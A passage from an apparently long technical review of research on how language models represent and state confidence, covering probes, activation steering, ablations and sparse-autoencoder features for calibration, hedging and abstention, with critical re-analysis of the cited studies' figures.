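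Most of the results also held for Qwen2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, ablating the line break had no effect, apparently because the end of the reasoning text holds the same information.

#### Confidence beyond token probability

Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the stored confidence just summarizes the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. At layer 40, the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token that produces the first word of the answer did not change the ratings. The researchers conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

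The extra 38% is variance in the model's stated confidence, and that variance may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The researchers built their steering direction entirely from correct answers, so it was not designed to capture the difference between right and wrong ones. The experiments locate where Gemma represents the confidence it is about to state, but they do not show how much information about correctness that confidence contains.

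### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of information directly in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times and took the share of right answers as its accuracy. They fitted a ridge probe to predict this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with measured accuracy at $r = 0.80$.

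A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. The two probes' directions were almost orthogonal, with cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that poorly calibrated statements are "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

Orthogonal probes can still give the same readings. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, probes that each read one of them have a cosine similarity of zero but agree perfectly. Miao and Ungar tested for this by removing ten directions at a time. Removing the accuracy directions left stated confidence 96% to 99% as predictable as before, and removing the stated-confidence directions left accuracy 72% to 96% as predictable. The two signals are mostly separate, though less cleanly than the cosine similarity suggests.

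The plotted probe results come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. If the separation exists before post-training, post-training cannot have created it, and part of the mismatch between what models encode and what they state predates the overconfidence of aligned models. A base model has also not been trained as an assistant to rate its own chances of being correct, so there is little reason to expect its stated confidence to follow its accuracy.

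#### When solving and rating are combined

Miao and Ungar next compared a prompt that asked only for a rating with one that also asked for a solution. They computed a confidence direction by taking the difference between the average hidden states of high- and low-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction in the same way. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21. With the combined prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect".

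The name is misleading because the combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the researchers read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could interfere. The reversal may instead reflect which questions fell into each group. If the combined prompt led the model to state higher confidence on harder questions, the average hidden state for high confidence would resemble the average for low accuracy, and the two directions would point opposite ways.

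#### Steering towards a probe's estimate

To correct the stated confidence, Miao and Ungar built a two-stage method:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving a problem. A rising curve fitted to graded validation questions then recalibrates the estimate.
2. The researchers measure, on the validation questions, how average stated confidence changes with steering strength. For each new question, they choose the strength that should produce the probe's estimate, and apply it while the model states its confidence.

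The model solves the problem in a separate run, which the steering leaves alone. These are the results on MATH, with stated confidence averaged over 50 samples per question:

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Reduction | Brier, unsteered | Brier, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times | 0.159 | 0.021 |
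| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Miao and Ungar report a 4- to 7-fold reduction in ECE, but their figures give a range of 3.4- to 10.6-fold. The model names are those of the base versions.

The Brier scores look very low because they compare confidence with each question's share of correct solutions, not with single right or wrong outcomes. The paper's token-probability baseline allows a rough check on them. For Qwen, the baseline confidence differed from measured accuracy by 0.747 on average and was nearly always too high, with a Brier score of 0.583. Subtracting 0.747 from every confidence would reduce that score by $0.747^2 \approx 0.558$ to 0.025, which is better than the steered score of 0.035. The equivalent correction would leave about 0.036 for Llama and 0.035 for Mistral. Steering did better than this for both models, so it added useful information about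 individual questions there.

That information came from the probe, which was trained on graded answers. The steering direction is largely unrelated to accuracy. To derive it, Miao and Ungar asked each question under 11 versions of the prompt, some with instructions to assume the model was probably wrong or to trust its reasoning. They then compared high and low ratings of the same question, which kept difficulty constant. The method thus makes the model state an outside estimate, and does not show that the model can use its own accuracy signal.

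Miao and Ungar applied steering directions from the base models to the aligned versions. At the strongest negative setting, average stated confidence fell from 88% to 11% in Llama, from 88% to 39% in Qwen and from 63% to 38% in Mistral. So the direction for stated confidence still works after post-training. They take this as a sign that aligned models still have a signal for accuracy but fail to read it out. However, they did not test the base models' accuracy probe on the aligned versions.

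### Using a probe to correct an aligned model

A related experiment intervened on aligned models and did improve the ranking of their answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct solve mathematics problems and then state "yes" or "no" to whether it was confident. It stated "yes" 97.5% of the time. Between the answer and that word, a probe at layer 18 estimated the chance $p$ that a confident answer was wrong. If $p$ was at least 50%, the method rescaled the output $z$ of each attention head in the next four layers:

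$$z' = \bigl(1 + (g-1)\,p\bigr)\,z$$

Attention heads move information between tokens, and $g$ is a fixed factor fitted for each head on graded answers. The intervention changed 82% of the unwarranted "yes" statements and 11% of the warranted ones to "no". The AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.665 to 0.903, and ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117. A version that acted on several tokens reduced ECE to 0.092 and lost only 5% of the warranted "yes" statements. In Gemma 3 4B, AUROC rose less, from 0.768 to 0.817.

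This intervention lowered confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, as required. The result shows that an aligned model's hidden states contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not reflect, and that later layers could pass that information on. But as in Miao and Ungar's method, a probe trained on graded answers chose which statements to change, so the result mostly reflects the probe's accuracy.

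Xi and colleagues trained a model on a probe's scores so that the final system would not need the probe. They used the probe to score a reasoning model's own responses, replaced the confidence stated in each response with the score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. The ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. Because fine-tuning changed the weights, however, the model may have learned to compute something that it did not represent before.

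### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the components that make models state high confidence in wrong answers. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which first answered a question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. The search went as follows:

1. They collected the wrong answers and replaced each with the correct one in the assistant's part of the conversation.
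2. They measured how the replacement changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.
3. They kept the cases in which the preference fell sharply.
4. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the fall, using gradients as a fast approximation to patching.
5. They ablated the most important connections and components to check the estimates.

For the second step, they compared the average score $z$ of a set $H$ of six numbers from 70 to 99 with that of a set $L$ of six numbers from 0 to 30:

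$$T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L} z_c$$

Of more than half a million connections, the top 2,000 to 3,000 were enough to reproduce 70% of the effect, and removing the top 3,000 cut $T$ by 74% to 79%. In Qwen, the important components were mostly feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, ablation showed that two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several feed-forward blocks were important. The most important of these blocks was in the last layer. Largely the same components mattered on PopQA, MMLU and NQ-open.

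#### Sensitivity to correctness

The replacement changes more than the answer's correctness, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the search with other substitutes for Qwen's wrong answers on PopQA. For example, when the model had called the politician Henry Feilden an architect, the substitutes were "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game".

| Substitute | Average change in $T$ | Top ten components shared with the original search |
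|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer in other words | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated term of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

All four substitutes lowered the model's preference for high confidence by similar amounts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given, whether or not it is correct.

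#### Calibration after the intervention

Zhao and colleagues then altered the top ten components at the token where the model produces its rating, either by replacing their outputs with an average (ablation) or by steering them away from high confidence. The best result by ECE was for Llama on PopQA, where ablation reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161.

Comparing this score with that of a constant forecast requires the model's accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy equals its average confidence minus its ECE. Llama's average confidence on PopQA was 77%, and subtracting its ECE gives an accuracy of about 20%, which implies a constant-forecast Brier score of 0.160. The same calculation gives Qwen's accuracy.

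| Model and questions | Accuracy | Intervention | ECE, before → after | Brier, after | Brier, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 20% | Ablation | 0.570 → 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| Llama, PopQA | 20% | Steering | 0.570 → 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 17% | Steering | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 21% | Steering | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
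| Qwen, MMLU | 62% | Steering | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

The ablated Llama did no better than a forecaster that always predicts 20%. This is a plausible result of the method, which replaces the components' contribution to each question with one average for all questions. Moderate steering keeps more of the differences between questions. Its Brier score is better than the constant forecaster's although its ECE is higher, so comparing the two interventions by ECE alone would favor the less useful one.

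Both interventions lower stated confidence, because Zhao and colleagues took their reference values from prompts on which the model preferred low numbers. This helps most where accuracy is low. On MMLU, where Qwen answered 62% of the questions correctly, even the best steering strength scored worse than assigning every answer the same confidence. Platt scaling, which needs labels but no access to the hidden states, reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether removing the tendency towards high confidence would reveal a better ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones.

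### Self-evaluation or default confidence

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the result of a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a mechanism that may impose high confidence by default. They studied models of different sizes, which may partly explain the disagreement. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that aligned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Such ratings contain little self-evaluation to study, whereas Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the scale.

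Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.06 in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues and 0.647 in those of Zhao and colleagues. Its ratings were so moderate in the first set of experiments that Kumaran and colleagues took their high-confidence examples from the class "Likely", which stands for 60% to 70%. The same weights can therefore produce moderate ratings or extreme overconfidence, depending on the questions and the prompt.

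The questions came from TriviaQA in one study and from PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, in the other. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that overconfidence depends on the task, and that it was worst where accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread out. The prompts differed too. Kumaran and colleagues listed ten classes with their probability ranges and quoted the answer inside the request. Zhao and colleagues asked for a bare number and left the answer in the assistant's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence is higher when the answer is in the assistant's turn than when it is in the user's. Asking for a number instead of a class probably matters less, at least in Gemma, whose ECE was 0.16 with numbers and 0.12 with classes.

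#### The selection of cases

The choice of cases may matter even more than the prompt. Zhao and colleagues studied only wrong answers for which the correct answer made the model less confident. In these cases, the model favours its own mistake over the truth. If it has learned that Feilden was an architect, a genuine self-evaluation would rate "politician" and "priest" equally low. The finding that correctness made little difference is therefore also what we would expect if the model were evaluating answers against its mistaken beliefs.

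One of the substitutes favours the default. An evaluation of how well an answer fits the question should rate "board game" far below "priest" as someone's occupation, but the two kinds of substitute lowered $T$ by similar amounts, 8.68 and 7.71. These similar drops are more consistent with a coarse check of whether the answer is the model's own.

The discarded cases include some in which the model was more confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one, which shows some sensitivity to the truth. When Zhao and colleagues ran their search on those cases, none of the top ten components matched the original ten. They take this as confirmation that the original components are specific to overconfidence. It also means that their main results leave out the part of the network most likely to contain a working self-evaluation mechanism.

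#### Two stages of one process

The two accounts may also describe successive steps. Kumaran and colleagues found the stored confidence at the line break in layers 21 to 26 of 62. Zhao and colleagues looked at the final token, and many of the components they identified were in the last third of the network. A model could evaluate its answer soon after writing it, and late components could then raise the number it states. Researchers could test this by ablating the late components and then swapping the line break's hidden state between questions. If the swap still moved the stated confidence, and the AUROC of that confidence rose, the late components would be masking a valid evaluation.

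In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or withdraw it. In four aligned models without extended reasoning, including Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. Part of this is expected if models simply withdraw answers with low confidence, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level.

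The information that Kumaran and colleagues found beyond token probability may thus be more about whether the model will stand by its answer than whether the answer is right. A model could then evaluate each answer in detail and still state high confidence in its mistakes, so the two accounts need not conflict. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the hidden state after the answer already predicted whether the model would later stand by it, along a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for correctness.

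## Interventions on hedging and declining to answer

Users see an assistant's uncertainty in wording such as "I think" or "possibly", or in a reply of "I don't know", and rarely as a confidence score. Researchers have tested whether internal uncertainty controls these responses, using the same kinds of intervention they use on numerical confidence.

Suppose a model hedges or declines whenever

$$g\,s > b$$

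where $s$ is the strength of an internal signal of uncertainty, $g$ is how strongly the later layers respond to it, and $b$ is everything that favours a plain answer. The signal can then relate to behaviour in three ways:

- **It drives behaviour.** The product $gs$ exceeds $b$ on some questions, and removing the signal makes the model answer them.
- **It is too weak.** The later layers respond to the signal, but $gs$ stays below $b$. Strengthening it produces hedging or refusal.
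- **It is unused.** Here $g$ is zero, so strengthening the signal changes nothing.

A probe reads only $s$, so it can be equally accurate in all three cases.

### A direction for hedged wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls hedging. They used instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found the direction as follows:

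1. They sampled several answers to each question, with a prompt that encouraged the model to express uncertainty.
2. Llama 3.1 70B rated how much doubt each answer conveyed, and they averaged the ratings for each question.
3. They collected the questions with the highest ratings and those with the lowest.
4. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last token of the question (high ratings minus low), much as Du and colleagues did for true and false statements, and scaled it to length 1.

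Adding this direction made answers more doubtful in all three models, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The direction from TriviaQA also worked on NQ-open and PopQA. These experiments show that one direction is enough to change expressed uncertainty. Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs it, but other directions might also change it.

Hedging correlated only moderately with semantic entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-open and 0.05 on PopQA. When a model's sampled answers disagree but its wording shows no doubt, it is likely to be wrong, so Ji and colleagues used both measures in a logistic regression to predict errors.

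| Model and questions | Declined | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, hedging | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 5% | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 43% | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 2% | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 15% | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 4% | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 37% | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

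The combination beat semantic entropy by 0.005 to 0.025 on TriviaQA and by 0.045 to 0.220 on PopQA, where the models declined far more questions. These refusals probably contributed to the larger gain, because the researchers did not count a refusal as an error. If a model guesses in some samples and declines in others, its semantic entropy is high, but its main reply may be "I don't know", which is not counted as an error. The hedging score identifies such cases. Part of the improvement therefore comes from detecting that the model declined, which a reader could already see from the reply.

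#### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

Ji and colleagues then steered the models on questions where they had detected a likely error. The strength of the steering was the gap between semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the hedging score. These are averages over the three question sets, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors, after | Declined | Right answers |
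|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% in relative terms. In the two smaller Llama and Mistral models, about two-thirds of that fall came from more refusals and the rest from errors that the models now hedged.

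The method made the models decline disproportionately often on questions they would have answered wrongly. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B declined an extra 13.0% of questions, which reduced wrong answers by 10.5 points and right answers by 2.5. About 81% of the new refusals therefore replaced errors, compared with the 59% of its original answers that were wrong. On NQ-open, the corresponding figures were 71% and 44%.

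This selectivity came from semantic entropy, which the researchers calculated from repeated samples. As with Miao and Ungar's steering method, the model expressed an estimate that came from outside the model. When a probe on the hidden states supplied the estimates instead, the reduction in Llama's confident errors shrank from 18% to 4% on TriviaQA and from 36% to 12% on PopQA, but stayed near 30% on NQ-open.

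Some of the effect did not depend on the direction. On TriviaQA, random vectors of the same size, applied to the same questions, lowered Llama's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the hedging direction lowered them to 19.0%. The gap was much larger on NQ-open, where random vectors lowered confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2% and the hedging direction lowered them to 26.2%.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

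Ji and colleagues set the amount of hedging themselves, so their experiment does not show what a model does with its own uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other aligned models 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

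Confidence in the first round predicted which questions the models declined in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence was a much better predictor than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%.

However, GPT-4o made poor use of this confidence. It declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of similar questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If the AUROC was the same here and the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, declining the 56.6% with the lowest confidence would have raised accuracy on the rest to about 94%. The prompt may partly explain this. It incorrectly told the model that some questions might have no correct option,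 so the model may have been judging the options as well as its own knowledge.

#### Steering the choice

Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B. They computed a direction from 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, where the margin compares the best of the four answers with the option to decline:

$$m = \max_{i\le 4} C_i - C_{\text{decline}}$$

Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

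The margin includes the probability of declining, which makes the size of the effect less surprising. The direction may partly represent the choice itself, as well as the confidence behind it. The same problem affects the paper's mediation analysis, which attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to answering. When a model always picks its most probable option, that shift is almost the same as the change in its choice.

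Steering also had a larger effect on how often Gemma answered than on which questions it answered. Under the strongest steering towards low confidence, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered in the opposite direction, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If its answers to the first group of questions stayed the same, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, so the questions that steering made Gemma decline were only slightly more likely to be answered wrongly than the rest.

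Neither Gemma's hidden states nor its token-based confidence predicted correctness well. A probe on the hidden states just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token-based confidence. After Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token-based and stated confidence, any remaining information about correctness in the hidden states did not predict whether the model would decline to answer. Both kinds of confidence helped predict declining in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse at identifying correct answers, so a signal can drive abstention without predicting errors well.

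### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A simpler signal may decide many refusals: whether the model recognizes the person or thing in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $a$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list:

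$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets every number below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of entries in use:

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_0$$

Because each hidden state can use only a few entries, an entry often represents one recognizable property of the text. Such entries are called features. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which researchers can use for steering.

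Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they compared the share of known and unknown names that activated it. They judged each feature by the category where it separated the two groups least well and chose the features that scored best, so a feature that only picked out famous athletes would not qualify. One of the chosen features was active on "LeBron James" and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown".

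#### From the base model to its chat version

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected refusals in the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction made it refuse slightly less often, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown.

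The additions were about twice as large as the hidden state itself, well outside the normal range. A removal experiment is therefore better evidence that the model uses the signal. Ferrando and colleagues changed every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state so that it could no longer write along the "unknown" direction $d$, which has length 1:

$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top}W$$

Refusals dropped sharply, so the chat model had been relying on that direction. Post-training had connected a feature from the base model to a new behaviour, which supports the view that post-training distorts internal representations rather than completely erasing them. The feature may still distinguish known from unknown names less well after post-training than before. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

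The features had less influence on what the model claimed about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the 2-billion-parameter model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the features changed its answers only modestly.

#### When a familiar name overrides a refusal

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method approximates the model's computation with sparse features and maps which features strengthen or suppress others on a given prompt. It identified a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default. When a question is about a familiar entity, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not trigger this suppression,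 so the model declines to name his sport.

The default of declining to answer depends on the chat format. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the same model continued with "Pickleball". Post-training therefore seems to have added a tendency to decline, which a familiar name can suppress.

To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, and the model claimed that he plays chess. Suppressing the same features on the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question, and the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit probably accounts for only part of the behaviour.

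The model can answer wrongly instead of declining when it recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one he did not write. Features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. These features affected whether the model answered, but they reflected familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of his papers. Familiarity can cause errors in a correctness probe in the same way.

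### Signals that are too weak

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found the opposite default in Qwen3-4B. They used short puzzles in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the text rules out one or two of them. If it rules out only one, the model should say that the pencil "might" be in either of the other two. On 300 such puzzles, the model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in a sentence, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

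The researchers decomposed the model's feed-forward blocks into sparse features with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a block's output from its input. Many features that were active on both kinds of puzzle supported the certain answer. A small group of features specific to uncertainty pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Suppressing the top 20 of these on correctly hedged puzzles reduced correct hedging from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features left certain answers unchanged.

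They then multiplied the activity of the 20 uncertainty features on puzzles where the model had been wrongly certain:

| Response format | Strength | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with "is" or "might" | 1.5 times | 23 of 34 |
| Sentence with "is" or "might" | 2.5 times | 32 of 34 |
| Answer or "I don't know" | 3 times | 30 of 82 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 | 3 times | 1 of 241 |

When the model answers in sentences, the same features make it hedge only if they are strong enough. They also affect refusals, but even tripling their strength leaves most refusal errors uncorrected. When the model gives numerical ratings, the average score fell slightly as the features grew stronger, so the features do affect the ratings. But in these errors the model gave the top rating an average probability of 95%, which was far too high for the features to overcome. How effective a signal appears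 can therefore depend on the form of the answer as well as on the signal.

Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only on puzzles the model had already got wrong. Their experiment shows that boosting the features can make the model hedge, but doing so everywhere might not improve calibration, because it could also add hedges where certainty is correct. The puzzles also contain all the evidence needed to answer them, so they do not test whether the model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge.

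The different defaults in Qwen and Claude need not conflict. One experiment tests whether a conclusion follows from a text, the other tests whether the model knows a fact, and the developers post-trained the two models differently. Qwen sounds too sure when an uncertainty signal is too weak, whereas Claude invents an answer when a familiarity signal is strong enough to suppress a refusal.

#### Missing information in a passage

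In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) also found that models respond to a stronger signal. They gave instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B passages that did or did not contain the answer to a question. They computed candidate directions by taking the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at many layers and tokens, then kept the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

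Adding enough of this direction made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them more likely to answer even when the passage was insufficient. Without steering, a threshold on the same direction identified unanswerable questions better than the models' replies did, even when the prompt told them to abstain if necessary. The models therefore represented whether a question was answerable and could use that information to abstain, but they often answered unanswerable questions anyway.

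The researchers chose the direction for its effect on abstention, so the 96% does not show that any accurate signal of missing information would work. But the direction also classified new questions well, although they had not selected it for that. Together, these results make it more likely that the model has a real signal and uses it weakly than that the direction merely triggers the word "unanswerable".

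### Signals that seem unused

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. But to show that models don't use such a representation, researchers would have to strengthen it and find no change in how often the models abstain.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested several interventions using medical messages. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. A linear probe separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

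That figure compares two different measures. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%, a gap of 26 points. The model's score also depended on a search for phrases such as "call your doctor", and a search that recognized more phrasings raised the share of hazards flagged from 45% to 73%.

The probe may also have been detecting who wrote each case rather than whether it was dangerous. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A rule that called every physician-written case a hazard would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached 0.964 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so differences in vocabulary could explain much of its performance.

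The table lists the main attempts to correct the missed hazards. The first two rows are for Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through tens of thousands of labelled concepts, and the others are for Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
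| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues steered Qwen using the average difference between hazards it had flagged and those it had missed. At strength 1, this did no better than a random direction, possibly because the steering was too weak. Ji and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 responded less to steering than Llama or Mistral because its hidden states are larger. At strength 10, steering corrected 24% of the missed hazards, which is more consistent with a weak influence than with none.

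Raising the autoencoder's hazard features changed no decisions, and neither did raising random features. The paper suggests that later layers compensated. But an intervention too small to affect the output would give the same result, so this does not establish that the model ignores the features. The counts also cover only hazardous messages. A model that flagged every message would correct all its misses and lose no detections, so even the successful steering needs a test on harmless messages.

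#### Unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B

The best evidence that a model can have an internal signal it doesn't use comes from a 2026 experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions. About a third of the questions have no definite answer because they are, for example, subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind), but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

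The model also declined 27.4% of the answerable questions (641 of 2,337), so its refusals had almost no relation to the property the probe detected. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than those it declined. If the model merely responded too weakly to the property, it should have declined the questions with the strongest signal.

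An unused signal would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Answering a subjective or hypothetical question is often reasonable, and declining an answerable trivia question is right if the model doesn't know the answer. The unanswerable questions also come from a different source, which could make them easy for a probe to recognize.

The experiment included no intervention, so it cannot show whether the model doesn't use the signal or other influences outweigh it. The direction that Lavi and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B also separates answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions, and adding it makes that model abstain on questions about passages. Adding the answerability direction in Llama 3.1 on SelfAware would test the two explanations directly. If refusals rose mainly on the unanswerable questions, the signal would normally be too weak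 to cause refusals. If refusals did not rise at any strength that kept the model's text coherent, the signal would be unused.

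## Control experiments on what a probe is reading

The probe that separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with 97% accuracy did not need any information about the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that the labels in that set depend only on the question. For example, "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable regardless of what a model knows.

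Whether an answer is correct depends on the model, since one model may have learned a fact that another has not. But correctness also correlates with simpler properties, and a probe will use any that help predict the labels.

| What the probe may use | Why it predicts correctness | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The model is better at some subjects than others | Test on topics absent from training, or compare with a classifier that sees only the question's text |
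| Difficulty | Most models fail on the same hard questions | Compare answers to the same question, or fit the probe to another model's hidden states |
| Fame of the person or thing | Models know more about famous people | Predict errors from a measure of fame alone |
| Answer type | Guessing works on a yes-or-no question | Remove or separate the types |
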